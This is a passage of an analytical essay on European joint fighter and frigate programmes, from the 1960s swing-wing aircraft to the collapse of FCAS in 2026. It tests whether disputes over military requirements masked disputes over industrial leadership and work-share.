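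Weight and timing fit less well. The Rafale weighs about ten tonnes empty, and the naval version about half a tonne more than the others, so France exceeded the limit it had called absolute. But a gain of that size is normal in fighter development, and the Rafale is still about a tonne lighter than the Typhoon. France also planned to have the Rafale in service by the mid-1990s, although budget cuts delayed it. If Sancho Gonzalez is right that France had wanted to wait until after the late 1990s, it changed its mind once the new aircraft was Dassault's own.

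The four-nation fighter was soon expected to exceed the 9.5-tonne limit agreed in Turin. In January 1986 the companies estimated that it would weigh 9.9 tonnes with the agreed provision for national equipment, and 10.5 tonnes if it met the air staffs' requirement in full. The British officer in charge of air requirements had already provided evidence that a realistic figure was above ten tonnes, and wondered only why the companies had admitted it so soon. The air force had therefore been right that a 9.5-tonne fighter could not do what it wanted, and Britain had signed the agreement even though its own experts did not believe the limit was realistic.

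Germany resisted the extra weight because of the cost. It accepted a maximum of ten tonnes in July 1987, and in 1988 the partners kept 9.75 tonnes as a target but listed items that could take the aircraft over the maximum. By then the RAF was using 10.57 tonnes in its performance studies. The remaining partners were still arguing over the aircraft's weight after France had left, which shows that such a dispute can arise without a company like Dassault. Cost was also a large part of their later quarrel over the radar.

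### How the tests come out

The exit test counts strongly against the idea that France's requirements were a pretext. France built a smaller fighter with smaller engines and a carrier version, and has operated it for decades. The exception is the planned date, since France dropped its preference for a late fighter when it no longer had a rival to delay. The test does not count against the idea that France tailored its requirements to its own industry's plans, because Dassault had begun the design five years before the talks and SNECMA was already planning the engine.

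The weight requirement passes the user test more clearly than the carrier requirement does. The French air force wanted a small aircraft and the RAF a larger one, and officers on both sides held these views in private as well as in public. The navy that would have used the carrier aircraft, however, had not signed the target and preferred an American fighter. It did need a new fighter, so the carrier result only weakly supports the proxy claim.

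The timing test gives a similarly mixed result. France had stated its preference for a light aircraft and a small engine by 1983, before the partners began to divide the work on this fighter, although the failure of 1981 makes that order of events less clear. French officials had also mentioned carriers in 1983, but they dropped the subject until the argument over leadership was at its worst. Within two months of raising it again, they were using it to ask for more work. France probably did need an aircraft that could fly from carriers, and revived the subject when it did for tactical reasons.

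The prediction test is inconclusive for the two countries that mattered most. Britain's companies and air force both wanted a large engine, and France's both wanted a small one, so either list predicts the same quarrel. Germany fits neither list well. MBB backed the heavier joint design, MTU was a partner in the larger engine, and the German air force was moving towards the British view by late 1984. Yet Wörner held out for 9.5 tonnes until after a ministerial meeting in May 1985, when his air staff and technical experts persuaded him to accept 9.75. Concern about cost and the chancellor's wish to stay close to France explain his position better than company interests or military needs do. The industrial list clearly succeeds only for Spain, which had no urgent requirement, took a middle position on thrust, and turned down a partnership in the Rafale because it expected the four-nation fighter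 to do more for its industry.

The concession test supports the proxy claim most strongly. Both sides compromised on the aircraft's specifications. France raised its thrust figure, and Britain lowered its weight figure from about 10.5 tonnes to 9.75, at least on paper. By the end they were only 2 kN apart on thrust. But neither would let the other's company lead the airframe work, and France reopened the work-shares in the same week that the technical gap almost closed. If the French government had cared mainly about engine size, it would have had good reason to ask for another meeting.

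This is still not proof, because the partners never made the offers that would have settled the question: a 9.75-tonne fighter with its design office in Paris, or an 8.5-tonne one under British leadership. Ritchie blames the failure on company rivalry, France's determination to dominate and a real gulf between the air forces' requirements, without ranking them. The requirements were mostly sincere, though the French engine figure was probably also tailored to SNECMA. But in July 1985 both Britain and France seem to have found leadership harder to concede than thrust or wing area.

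## The Franco-German-Spanish fighter, 2017–2026

The partners in Europe's next big fighter project agreed on requirements early. France and Germany announced the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in July 2017 and signed a joint statement of what it should do in April 2018. Dassault and Airbus agreed in principle that month to work on it together. The partners then argued for most of eight years over how to divide the work and what it meant to lead. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that the two countries needed different aircraft, and in June they gave up the fighter. Whether requirements were the real reason they gave it up depends partly on what Germany had accepted at the start.

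FCAS was to consist of a crewed fighter, drones flying alongside it, and a data network called the "combat cloud" connecting them. The fighter would replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters from about 2040.

### What Germany accepted in 2018

General André Lanata, the head of the French air force, and Lieutenant General Erhard Bühler, the German head of military planning, signed the common requirements at the Berlin air show on 26 April 2018. The German defence ministry's factsheet *Future Combat Air System* (BMVg, 2018) describes the document as an abstract framework from which the countries would derive specific requirements, and says it does not divide roles or work between the countries or their companies. The factsheet mentions neither aircraft carriers nor nuclear weapons.

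The clearest evidence that the document covered carriers comes from two French senators. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret (2020) report in *Rapport d'information n° 642 (2019-2020)* that the document included France's request for an aircraft able to land on a carrier, although Germany has no carrier. It also included Germany's need to fly its NATO missions. The senators wrote that the fighter had to meet both countries' nuclear needs by carrying French nuclear weapons and the American bombs that German aircraft carry for NATO.

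German officers knew that France would not bargain over either capability. Defense News' *French officials stake out sovereign bits in Franco-German warplane bid* (2018) quotes Major General Jean-Pascal Breton, who led the project for France, telling a Berlin conference that because of the French deterrent "we don't want any countries to dictate to us what to do". His German counterpart, Brigadier General Gerald Funke, compared the planned aircraft to a smartphone on which each country would load its own apps. Officials from both countries expected to settle their differences amicably.

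Funke's comparison applies better to mission software than to a carrier aircraft's undercarriage. Germany had agreed to a common design that could serve French carriers, but there is no sign that it had agreed to fly or pay for the carrier version.

The carrier requirement passes the user test (whether the service that would use a feature asked for it) more easily than in 1985, when the French navy preferred an American fighter. In October 2019 the navy's chief of staff, Admiral Christophe Prazuck, described to the Senate a new fighter weighing around 30 tonnes, against 24 tonnes for a fully loaded naval Rafale. France was considering a carrier of about 70,000 tonnes to operate it, compared with 42,000 for its present ship. French officials were now planning the ship around the aircraft, whereas in 1985 they had argued from the limits of an existing ship. The requirement still helped Dassault,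 because Dassault had designed a carrier fighter and Airbus had not.

### Leading with a third of the work

In 2018, ministers also agreed that France would lead on the fighter and that Germany, in return, would lead on the joint tank and the Eurodrone. Dassault became prime contractor for the aircraft, with Airbus's German-based defence business as its main partner. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret call the rule behind this "best athlete", meaning that each company leads the work in which it has already proved its skill. The governments hoped to avoid another A400M, the European transport aircraft that had gone far over budget and fallen far behind schedule.

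Airbus was to lead the "system of systems", which the companies at first understood to mean the project as a whole. By February 2020 the partners had divided the project into areas of work called pillars, and Airbus led the ones for drones and the combat cloud. Airbus probably had less say over the whole project than it had expected.

German objections to French leadership began with the engine. The governments had chosen France's Safran to lead, with Germany's MTU as main partner, and critics in Germany argued that this would penalise German industry. The dispute delayed the contract for a demonstrator, an experimental aircraft to test the technology, until the two companies agreed in early 2020 to form an equally owned joint venture. French politicians worried about further complaints. In the French Senate's *Committee Examination* of the report, one speaker warned against letting the Germans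 hear that they had been "poorly served", since their companies were heavily represented in every pillar.

These disputes concerned small sums. The partners awarded a €65 million concept study in February 2019 and a €155 million contract for early demonstrator work a year later, about €90 million of it for the aircraft. France and Germany each paid half. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret expected spending to reach about €4 billion by 2026 and €8 billion by 2030, and cited estimates of €50–80 billion for the whole programme. By 2026, reports usually gave €100 billion. None of these totals had a published breakdown, so the higher figure may reflect a wider definition of the programme as much as rising costs.

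Spain formally joined in June 2019. Its electronics company Indra took the lead on sensors, and Airbus's Spanish business joined the work on the fighter. The work had been split equally between France and Germany and was now split into thirds. Dassault, the prime contractor for the fighter, had one third, while Airbus, which represented both Germany and Spain, had two. Jean-Pierre Maulny, who co-wrote the 2007 study of European equipment programmes, has blamed the trouble on the original 50/50 split. An equal partner has little reason to accept another company's direction, and Spain's entry made it even harder for Dassault to lead the project.

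In 2022 the companies could not agree on work-share or on access to each other's existing technology, and RUSI reports that the dispute went to the highest political level. That December the governments signed a €3.2 billion contract for the next stage of demonstrator work. The contract kept Dassault as prime contractor and kept the work divided into thirds. Within a few years the heads of both companies complained publicly about the arrangement.

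### The second phase that nobody signed

The programme was due to move to a more advanced development phase in 2025, but Dassault and Airbus did not submit the required bids. Over the summer and autumn, officials and then ministers tried and failed to resolve the dispute.

SLDinfo's *An Update on FCAS* (2025) reports that Dassault demanded clear authority as prime contractor, protection for its intellectual property, and 51 per cent of the industrial work instead of a third. Press reports in July 2025 had put the French demand at around 80 per cent. The two figures may refer to different packages of work, or the higher one may have been an opening bid or a hostile leak. The lower figure is safer to use, and it would still have changed the project considerably.

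If the three governments each paid €3 billion towards a €9 billion phase, Dassault would receive €4.59 billion at 51 per cent, of which €1.59 billion would come from German and Spanish taxpayers. Under *juste retour*, either France would have to pay more or Airbus would need extra work elsewhere. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, reportedly suggested a trade in which Dassault got its 51 per cent and Airbus got more of the drone work.

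Airbus accepted Dassault as prime contractor but insisted on its share of the work. It refused to become a subcontractor on an aircraft when Germany and Spain were paying two thirds of the cost. The dispute was now over design authority, and whether Dassault, with a third of the work, could exercise it over Airbus, which had two thirds.

Dassault had a reasonable argument for its position. Its representatives had told the French senators that Neuron, a six-country experimental stealth drone project, worked well because the partners understood and accepted who was in charge. Dassault also argued that its survival was at stake. It had not developed a new combat aircraft since the Rafale in the 1980s, and its chief executive, Éric Trappier, called FCAS an "existential project". French politicians largely agreed. A section heading in an Assemblée nationale opinion on the defence budget stated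 that the fighter could go ahead only if Dassault was clearly recognised as its leader.

This case was also partly military, since France had good reason to want a French company in control of its nuclear-armed aircraft. But a company can control the relevant wiring and software without doing 51 per cent of the work. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret had recommended in 2020 that the partners protect each company's existing technology and ensure every country could maintain and modify the system after it entered service. That would have met much of the military need without changing anyone's share of the work.

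### When the carrier became a problem

By late 2025 officials were discussing scaling the programme back to the combat cloud, without a joint fighter. That November, Germany revealed a group called the Combat Fighter System Nucleus. RUSI understands that German companies were using it to coordinate their work in case FCAS failed. IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, broke with Dassault and called for two separate fighters. The governments had promised a joint statement by Christmas but did not issue one, and they reached no settlement at the Munich Security Conference in mid-February.

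Merz gave his military reason in a podcast interview a few days after the conference. He said that France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier, and that the German armed forces did not currently need one. He called this a real problem with the requirements, not a political quarrel. He also wondered whether Germany would still need a crewed fighter in twenty years.

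Merz's objection does poorly on the timing test. Germany had known since 2018 that France needed the fighter to operate from carriers and carry nuclear weapons. It had signed the common requirements, paid for the concept study and agreed to the contract of December 2022. There is little sign that Berlin treated either need as an obstacle during those years. Merz publicly cited them as a reason to separate only after the companies had failed to bid, when German industry was already preparing to continue without Dassault.

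There are innocent explanations for the delay. Breton had said in 2018 that the partners would not freeze the design specifications until 2030, so the requirements were still open under the programme's own timetable. The earlier agreements had also committed Germany to relatively little money, and a government may put up with its partner's expensive features while it is paying for studies, then object when it has to pay for the aircraft. Merz had been chancellor only since May 2025, and his predecessors had made the agreements he was questioning. These explanations would be more convincing if the German air force had pressed the objection during the earlier phases, but the public record contains Funke's optimism about a common aircraft and no comparable German military protest.

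### Blaming the companies

In March 2026 the two governments each appointed a mediator, but the mediators could not find a solution. Merz and President Emmanuel Macron discussed the fighter at a summit in Montenegro in early June and concluded that they could not break the deadlock. German officials announced the decision on 8 June.

Their explanation differed from the one Merz had given in February. Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) quotes a German government official saying the leaders agreed that the companies would be unable to "come together on building a joint combat aircraft". An official in Macron's office also blamed the industrial partners, and neither official mentioned carriers or nuclear weapons.

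This account benefited both governments because it let Merz and Macron part without accusing each other, but it was incomplete. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reports that the two sides had widely differing requirements as well as disputes over control, and repeats Merz's doubts about carriers, nuclear weapons and crewed fighters. Still, a German official who had a sound military reason to offer chose to cite the quarrel between the companies. If Berlin had believed that the French requirements made a joint aircraft impossible, it could have said so without blaming Macron, since France had been open about them from the beginning.

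The concession test supports the same conclusion, but with less evidence than in 1985. Airbus had conceded the title of prime contractor, and Faury had reportedly been willing to trade shares, but Trappier continued to reject any "co-managed" fighter. No reported offer would have removed the carrier equipment from the German aircraft, or made France pay for it, in return for an agreement on everything else. The mediators may have discussed such offers privately. If they did not, the negotiators were working on the companies' problem without addressing the one the chancellor had stated.

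The idea of building two aircraft fits both explanations. Merz asked in February whether the partners should build one or two, and the union and German industry wanted two. Two fighters would have given each air force what it needed and Airbus a fighter of its own to lead.

Merz was also under pressure at home. Most of Germany's combat aircraft industry is in Bavaria, and the Christian Social Union (CSU), the Bavarian sister party of Merz's Christian Democrats, was well placed to lobby for it within the government. RUSI adds that the industry had gained political importance as German carmakers struggled. German politicians had previously accepted compromises on the fighter for the sake of the joint tank, but German tank makers were now growing so quickly that they no longer needed the bargain. Macron was politically weak and had little influence over Dassault. This resembles DeVore and Weiss's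 account of earlier French programmes, except that the German government was now protecting its companies too.

### Whether German needs had changed

The best case for taking Merz at his word is that Germany's military position in 2026 was not what it had been in 2018.

The nuclear role had changed most. In April 2020 Germany planned to replace its Tornados with a mixture of Eurofighters and American F-18s. In 2022 it chose the F-35 for the nuclear role instead and ordered 35. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret expected the F-35 to remain in service until around 2080, about as long as the FCAS fighter. Germany therefore no longer needed the joint aircraft for its nuclear mission, which left France as the only one of the two countries that wanted it to carry nuclear weapons.

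This change was real, but it does not fit the dates well. Germany chose the F-35 in March 2022 and approved the €3.2 billion FCAS contract nine months later. If the American aircraft had made a nuclear-capable joint fighter pointless, the German government either did not recognise this at the time or did not consider it a reason to withhold approval. The F-35 order also has no bearing on the carrier requirement, which Germany never shared.

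Germany's much larger defence budget changed its options more than its needs. In 2018 a German government that disliked the carrier equipment could afford few alternatives to paying for part of it. By 2026 it could consider a separate aircraft, which would explain why a difference that had seemed tolerable for eight years no longer did. But the money also made it easier for Airbus and its German suppliers to demand a larger role. RUSI thinks it encouraged both industry and government to try to reproduce some of the skills Dassault had been contributing.

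Merz's doubts about crewed fighters were potentially the most serious, since they would have applied to a fighter built with any partner. The war in Ukraine had involved large numbers of drones, and an aircraft that enters service in 2040 may fly until 2080. If Germany had then invested in drones, his doubts would look sincere.

### What each country has chosen since

Germany has not done so. Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026) reports that two days after the announcement, Airbus and seven other German companies launched Team Gen 6, an alliance to build a sixth-generation fighter. They pressed the government to choose a path before the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *German ‘Team Gen 6’ Urges Future Fighter Decision This Year*. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said in June that with hindsight Germany would not set up a programme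 in the same way again. Sprenger (2026), in *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*, reports that he was also considering buying more American aircraft.

At the beginning of December, Germany was still undecided. In *Pistorius* (2026), a report by the German news site aero.de, the minister expects a decision in principle by the end of March 2027 and says he is very interested in a role for German industry. Prior (2026), in *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision*, writes that at least €80 billion is at stake. Germany could develop a new aircraft with Sweden, join GCAP, or buy more F-35s, possibly while waiting for one of the other two.

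All three options are crewed fighters, so Merz's doubts about crewed aircraft do poorly on the exit test so far. His objection to the carrier does better, because no version Germany is likely to buy would have to operate from a ship. However, Germany would also choose a land-based aircraft if it had left entirely for industrial reasons. Only a German decision to pay for carrier equipment would count against his objection, and nobody expects one.

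France has moved faster. On 10 June the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the Senate that French industry could build the next fighter by 2040, according to Boursorama's *Quel successeur au Rafale sans le Scaf?* (2026). Lausson (2026) reports in *Successeur du Rafale* that her ministry plans to begin a prototype phase in 2027 and full development in 2029. France is also investing in an upgraded Rafale, the F5, and in drones to accompany it. In *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*, Newdick (2026) expects these to carry French combat aviation deep into the 2030s.

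Little can be learned about France from the exit test until France settles the design of its new aircraft. The Rafale already carries nuclear weapons and lands on a carrier, and it would be surprising if France dropped either capability from its successor. Those French requirements were almost certainly sincere, as most of France's were in 1985.

Trappier's statements since the break show the importance he places on French leadership. Before June he had insisted that Dassault could build the fighter alone. On 1 July he told senators that it had the skill but not the money, according to Grosswald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture*. He was open to a partner from outside Europe on condition that France clearly led, even though a new partner would bring its own military requirements, perhaps very different from France's. Boursorama's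 *Super Rafale* (2026) reports that in August he said Dassault did not do co-development with foreign countries but would offer them cooperation, and that he estimated a "Super Rafale" could be ready between 2033 and 2035.

### Why German officials might prefer Sweden

In October a leaked paper by German defence ministry officials recommended developing the new fighter with Sweden and Spain rather than joining GCAP. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann 2026) reports that the officials considered the three countries' military requirements very similar and their starting points comparable. They proposed a joint venture between Airbus and Sweden's Saab, with Saab's existing Gripen E filling the gap until the new aircraft was ready.

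In April, RUSI had reached a different view of the requirements, noting that German and Swedish needs traditionally differ and that their published concepts might not match in payload, performance or power. Sweden has historically preferred a compact fighter that can operate from dispersed sites, whereas Germany relies on large main bases. Neither country has an obvious supplier for a new engine.

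The ministry's officials may know more than outside analysts about what both air forces want, and dispersed bases have become more attractive to everyone since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But in 2026 Germans cited differences with France as a reason to separate, while describing Sweden's needs as very similar to their own. RUSI saw differences between Germany's needs and those of both countries. Sweden also offers Germany a greater role in shaping a new fighter than France would. The German aerospace association BDLI considers cooperation with Saab more feasible than joining GCAP, provided the partners are equals, and the government aims in its aviation strategy to lead a new fighter programme or have a substantial part in shaping it.

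A German government that cared only about its companies would favour Sweden, because the GCAP partners have already divided most of their work. If it cared only about its air force, it would have more reason to consider GCAP, whose first aircraft is due in 2035, whereas Prior reports that a German-Swedish fighter would not be ready before 2040. Prior also reports that the ministry has suggested ordering more F-35s to cover any gap. On the prediction test, the officials' preference is therefore closer to what industrial interests would predict.

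There are two reasons for caution. Germany does not urgently need the earlier date, since it expects its Eurofighters to serve alongside their successor for decades after 2040. Linnemann also suggests that someone may have leaked the paper deliberately to get better terms from the GCAP countries. If so, the paper is better evidence of how Germany bargains than of what it wants. Pistorius had not endorsed the paper.

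Germany's next decision would be a clearer test of its motives if it had to choose between industrial leadership and the aircraft that best met its military requirements. If it accepts a small share of GCAP in March 2027 because the aircraft suits the air force and arrives sooner, the military explanation for leaving FCAS will look stronger than it does now. Military requirements alone will hardly explain the decision if Germany signs with Saab only after securing equal leadership for Airbus, and buys F-35s to cover the wait.

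## What other joint programmes show

Dassault was central to both failed fighter projects, so the apparent pattern could be peculiar to one company. The Anglo-French swing-wing aircraft of the 1960s also involved Dassault, but two frigate projects and the quarrel over the Eurofighter's radar did not. In these four disputes, governments' stated reasons included tight budgets, recent war experience and bad management.

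### The swing-wing aircraft, 1965–67

In May 1965 Britain and France agreed to develop two aircraft together. A French company would lead on the airframe of the smaller one, the Jaguar, and Rolls-Royce on its engine. History Today reports that Britain assumed the roles would be reversed on the larger one, the Anglo-French Variable Geometry aircraft (AFVG), with the British Aircraft Corporation leading on the airframe. France had not agreed to this. Britain wanted the AFVG for long-range strike and reconnaissance, while France wanted a strike aircraft that could fly from carriers.

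Five months later, while negotiations on the joint aircraft continued, the French defence ministry ordered a swing-wing prototype from Dassault. Dassault Aviation's company history *Mirage G* dates the order to 18 October 1965. The French air force and naval aviation were both interested in the Mirage G, so swing wings pass the user test. But France was also paying Dassault to learn how to build such an aircraft alone.

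By early 1967, people in both the British and French industries were worried about the leadership of the AFVG. Paul Willert of Rolls-Royce told the British government's chief scientific adviser that Marcel Dassault was not inclined to cooperate "on anything like level terms". The head of a French equipment company expected the project to fail if France led on the engine and Britain on the airframe.

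In May 1967 France asked for higher performance, which raised the projected costs by 20 per cent. British officials assumed that France was trying to distinguish the AFVG from the Mirage F1, which it was buying from Dassault at the same time. They cautiously accepted the new figures, provided that BAC led. In mid-June the French government, under economic pressure, looked for £150 million of savings in military spending for 1968–70, and within days it decided to withdraw.

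Britain had accepted the requirement, so by the concession test it was not what drove France out. On 5 July the British defence secretary, Denis Healey, attributed the withdrawal solely to the French budget and said the two countries fully agreed on the specification and costs (Hansard, 1967). Two weeks earlier, he had said that he and his French counterpart, Pierre Messmer, had also agreed on work-sharing, subject to approval by their governments (Hansard, 1967). Healey had reason to be tactful, because he still wanted French cooperation on the Jaguar and on helicopters. He did not list leadership of the airframe among the agreed points in either statement.

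What France did next supports the budget explanation. In September 1967 Dassault began specifying a swing-wing aircraft with two engines, and a year later the government ordered two prototypes. The air force considered buying 60 but could not afford them. One prototype reached Mach 2.34 in 1973, but France never put the design into production. France gave up this Dassault aircraft for lack of money, so it could have given up the joint one for the same reason.

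The French cuts in 1967 ended the joint aircraft, the AFVG, but spared Dassault's prototype. Messmer told Healey privately that France would pay only for prototypes, because it could not risk falling behind in swing-wing technology. The prototypes also kept Dassault's designers in practice for much less than the AFVG would have cost. France probably had to make cuts because it was short of money, but concern for its own design capability helps to explain why it cut the AFVG rather than the prototype.

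IRSEM (2025) offers another explanation, linking the French exit to Britain's decision in February 1967 to acquire fifty American F-111s. That purchase reduced Britain's dependence on the joint aircraft, but the Labour government had planned to have both, and Healey and Messmer reached their agreement after February. James and Judkins (2010), in *Chute libre avant le décollage*, emphasise the two countries' unequal bargaining power and Britain's growing commitment to a project that many observers expected to fail. That would explain why British officials were willing to accept a 20 per cent increase from a partner they already suspected.

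### A NATO frigate and its successor

Eight allies tried to design a common warship, the NATO Frigate Replacement for the 1990s (NFR-90). Feasibility studies that began in 1985 concluded that a modular design, with a shared hull and some national equipment, would make this possible. In 1992 Steinberg listed it among the most visible transatlantic projects that governments had abandoned.

The partners disagreed over the ship's main anti-ship missile. France wanted its own Exocet, and most of the others preferred the American Harpoon. Harpoon had the longer range, but the frigates these countries later built suggest that industrial interests mattered more. French ships carried Exocet, and Italian ships of the same class carried an Italian missile. Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, which did not make a comparable missile, chose Harpoon. Company interests predict these choices better than geography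 does, since France and Italy both operate in the Mediterranean.

The missile dispute can't have been enough to end the frigate programme. Both missiles are fired from canisters on deck, and France and Italy later put different missiles on largely the same ship. The dispute was plainly industrial, but the partners could have settled it at modest cost.

Britain worried most about anti-ship missiles. In the Falklands war of 1982, Argentine Exocets sank the destroyer *Sheffield* and the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* and damaged another destroyer. The Royal Navy wanted a close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that shoots at a missile in its last seconds of flight, but the common design did not have one. No leading British manufacturer stood to gain from this requirement. After the war, Britain bought the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper.

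Britain did almost the opposite of what the proxy claim predicts. In 1988 it considered leaving the project, but it stayed to secure work for its shipyards and equipment makers. It left in 1989 because it feared that the frigate would not adequately replace its Type 42 air-defence destroyers. The United States also withdrew, because its navy wanted a ship for several kinds of mission. It was already building one, the *Arleigh Burke* destroyer, so its position passes the exit test.

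Work-share may have mattered less because each navy could expect its own yards to build its hulls, which left mainly the weapons, radars and electronics to fight over. Steinberg found that shipbuilding remained highly national, with each country keeping its own champions and few links between them. Partners in a fighter programme, by contrast, usually divide a single airframe between them.

Britain tried again in 1992 with France and Italy, in a project called Horizon. The Royal Navy still wanted longer-range air defence than the others, but the partners found a reasonable solution in which all three would use the same family of air-defence missiles and Britain would fit a more powerful radar of its own.

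In the Horizon frigate project, companies from Britain, France and Italy worked through a joint venture, and the three governments could not agree on a prime contractor with clear authority or on who would supply the ship's combat system. The schedule slipped while Britain's existing destroyers aged. Britain left in April 1999 and built the Type 45 destroyer under a British prime contractor, but it stayed in the joint missile programme.

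The Type 45 has the powerful radar Britain had asked for, so the requirement was probably sincere. But Britain could have had that radar on the joint ship, which makes air defence a poor explanation for its departure. Leaving did not get Britain a ship sooner than its former partners either. Italy commissioned its first Horizon frigate in 2007 and Britain its first Type 45 in 2009, although ministers could not have known this in 1999.

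That leaves management, which in this case largely meant who would lead. Horizon therefore supports the view that disputes over leadership can break up a joint project. But it is weak evidence that disputes over requirements are a proxy for disputes over leadership, because British ministers complained openly about the management and had no need to disguise the complaint as a requirement.

### The Eurofighter's radar

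The four countries that stayed together after France left the fighter talks took more than four years to choose a radar. Ritchie reports that by March 1986 Britain wanted a radar developed from a design by Ferranti, an electronics company whose radar business was in Edinburgh. Germany favoured a radar based on the American APG-65, which it had already chosen for its Phantom fighters. The choice narrowed to the ECR-90, from a group led by Ferranti, and the MSD-2000, from a group led by Germany's AEG.

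Britain's GEC, which was much larger than Ferranti, was the partner of Germany's AEG, so the British government was supporting one British company against another. GEC's chairman, a former cabinet minister, asked to meet the new defence secretary in 1989, but officials advised against it.

Germany appears to have tailored the radar specification. In autumn 1987 the four countries agreed on the range at which the radar should detect an aircraft. Germany then withdrew its agreement and questioned a software standard it had also approved. Ritchie concludes that the German changes would have relaxed the specification where this helped the radars Germany preferred. His account relies on British files, but Italy and Spain had also lost patience by then. On the timing test, this is stronger evidence than anything from the talks with France, because Germany changed its requirements while choosing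 between known products.

It is less clear that Germany did this to get work for AEG. Siemens had joined Ferranti's group by early 1989, so a German company would have had a place whichever radar won, yet Germany held out for another year. Germany's position on engines also fits badly with a wish to protect its industry. The first prototypes needed a temporary engine until the Eurofighter's own was ready, and Germany argued for the American GE404 over the RB199, which a British-German-Italian consortium had built for the Tornado. In 1988 the German defence minister revealed that some members of his party wanted to consider an improved GE404 for the production aircraft as well. Choosing it would have taken work from the German engine maker MTU.

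German officials worried about costs throughout. Parliament had set a rigid budget for the fighter, and the German aircraft company MBB had to fit the radar into the airframe, so Germany would suffer most if the radar was late. Many people in the German government, air force and press were also resentful because they thought Britain was coming to dominate the airframe, the engine and the radar.

In 1989 Germany's objections moved from the price of the ECR-90 to its technical risk, and then to who would pay for delays. A joint British-German review found that the ECR-90 and its rival were about equally risky. Both radars met Germany's needs, but only the ECR-90 met those of Britain and Italy. Germany then asked for a guarantee against extra costs, which it estimated at 100–120 million marks in June and 220 million in August.

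Events soon justified the German concern, although shifting objections usually suggest a pretext. In September Ferranti revealed losses of £215 million after a fraud at an American company it had bought. By November the head of British defence procurement was advising that Britain itself could not place such a large contract with Ferranti.

British officials had meanwhile asked whether AEG's group could improve the MSD-2000 radar. The group offered extra features for 49 million marks, most of which Germany would pay, but British specialists found that the radar still fell short. A government that cared only about saving Ferranti is unlikely to have asked. But GEC would have shared in the MSD-2000, so Britain was not offering to give up all the work.

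In January 1990 GEC agreed to buy Ferranti's defence business for £310 million. Britain also offered Germany a guarantee, backed by the companies, of up to 200 million marks against the cost of radar delays. The German defence minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, agreed to recommend the ECR-90. AEG's radar business, by then called TST, later replaced Siemens in the winning group. The governments signed the final agreement in May.

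The German minister, Stoltenberg, changed his position once a solvent company owned the radar and someone else would pay for delays, although nobody had weakened the specification. TST's inclusion may have made the decision easier to defend at home, but in Ritchie's account it came after Stoltenberg had accepted the ECR-90 in principle. The concession test therefore suggests that Germany's technical arguments stood in mainly for worries about cost, which only partly fits the proxy claim.

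The four cases compare as follows:

| Programme | Requirement in dispute | Companies that could gain | Outcome | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing-wing aircraft | Higher performance, at French request | Dassault | France withdrew in 1967 | Budget cuts, and a preference for keeping Dassault's own project |
| NFR-90 | Anti-ship missile; close-in gun; wider range of missions | French and American missile makers; none in Britain for the gun | Britain and the United States left | Mostly different military needs |
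| Horizon | Range of air defence | British radar and shipbuilding companies | Britain left in 1999 but kept the missile | Management and leadership, stated openly |
| Eurofighter radar | Detection range and software | Ferranti; AEG and GEC | Partners chose the ECR-90 in 1990 | German concern about cost and risk |

### What happened when governments relaxed fair return

If governments argue over requirements because work-share is at stake, a looser rule for dividing the work should reduce the arguments. Governments created the procurement agency OCCAR partly to try such a rule. It balances work against payments across several programmes and years.

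Suppose country C pays €200 million into each of three joint programmes, for a helicopter, a missile and a lorry. Its companies win €150 million of work on the helicopter, €170 million on the missile and €280 million on the lorry. Under the strict rule, the partners would have to move €80 million of helicopter and missile work to C and the same amount of lorry work away from it. Under OCCAR's rule, they can leave the contracts where they are, because C has paid €600 million in total and its companies have won €600 million of work.

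This makes it easier to choose the best supplier, but lorry contracts do not give C's helicopter designers any work. If C's government fears losing its only helicopter company, the overall balance does not help. C also has to trust that later programmes will let it recover a shortfall. A shortfall on one very large programme can be almost impossible to recover. If C paid €2 billion towards a transport aircraft and received €1.7 billion of work, the €300 million gap would be bigger than its whole payment for the lorry.

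Seven countries ordered 180 A400M military transport aircraft through OCCAR in May 2003 for about €20 billion. They wanted to avoid the usual arrangements, so they gave Airbus a fixed-price contract as the single prime contractor and expected it to run the programme much as it ran its airliner programmes.

European governments pressed Airbus to choose a European engine, although Pratt & Whitney Canada, which belonged to an American group, had made an offer reported to be about 20 per cent cheaper. The rival European group cut its price, and Airbus chose it shortly before the contract was signed. Its members were Rolls-Royce, France's Snecma, Germany's MTU and Spain's ITP, one company from each of the four largest customers. The result resembled the unwritten form of fair return that Steinberg had expected.

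ITP's history shows how one work-share can lead to another. As the Eurofighter partners prepared to start development in 1988, Spain was due 13 per cent of the engine work but had hardly any company able to do it. The British ambassador in Madrid warned that the intended contractor, SENER, had no significant technical capability and that its factory was "no more than a green field". Spain's industry minister feared having to pay for a plant that would be redundant within a decade. Rolls-Royce helped solve the problem by setting up ITP with SENER. Fifteen years later, ITP was one of the four companies with a claim on the A400M's engine.

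Governments may have had a military reason to prefer the European engine, since they would not need North American permission to export or modify it. But they could have sought guarantees from the Canadian supplier first, and the public argument was mostly about European industry.

The engine was one of the programme's main technical problems. Its control software took much longer to certify than planned, and the aircraft first flew in December 2009, almost two years late. In 2010 the customers agreed to provide another €3.5 billion. The choice of supplier does not explain all of the delay and extra cost, because the Canadian engine would also have needed development and the A400M had other faults.

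The A400M counts against the idea that *juste retour* itself causes the disputes. Governments intervened to protect their engine makers even though the formal rule had been relaxed. This suggests the rule is largely a symptom of concern for national champions, which persists when the rule changes. But the case is not a clean test of the proxy claim, because work still followed orders quite closely in practice, and because governments asked for a European engine directly instead of rewriting the aircraft's requirements to exclude the Canadian one.

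### What fair return costs

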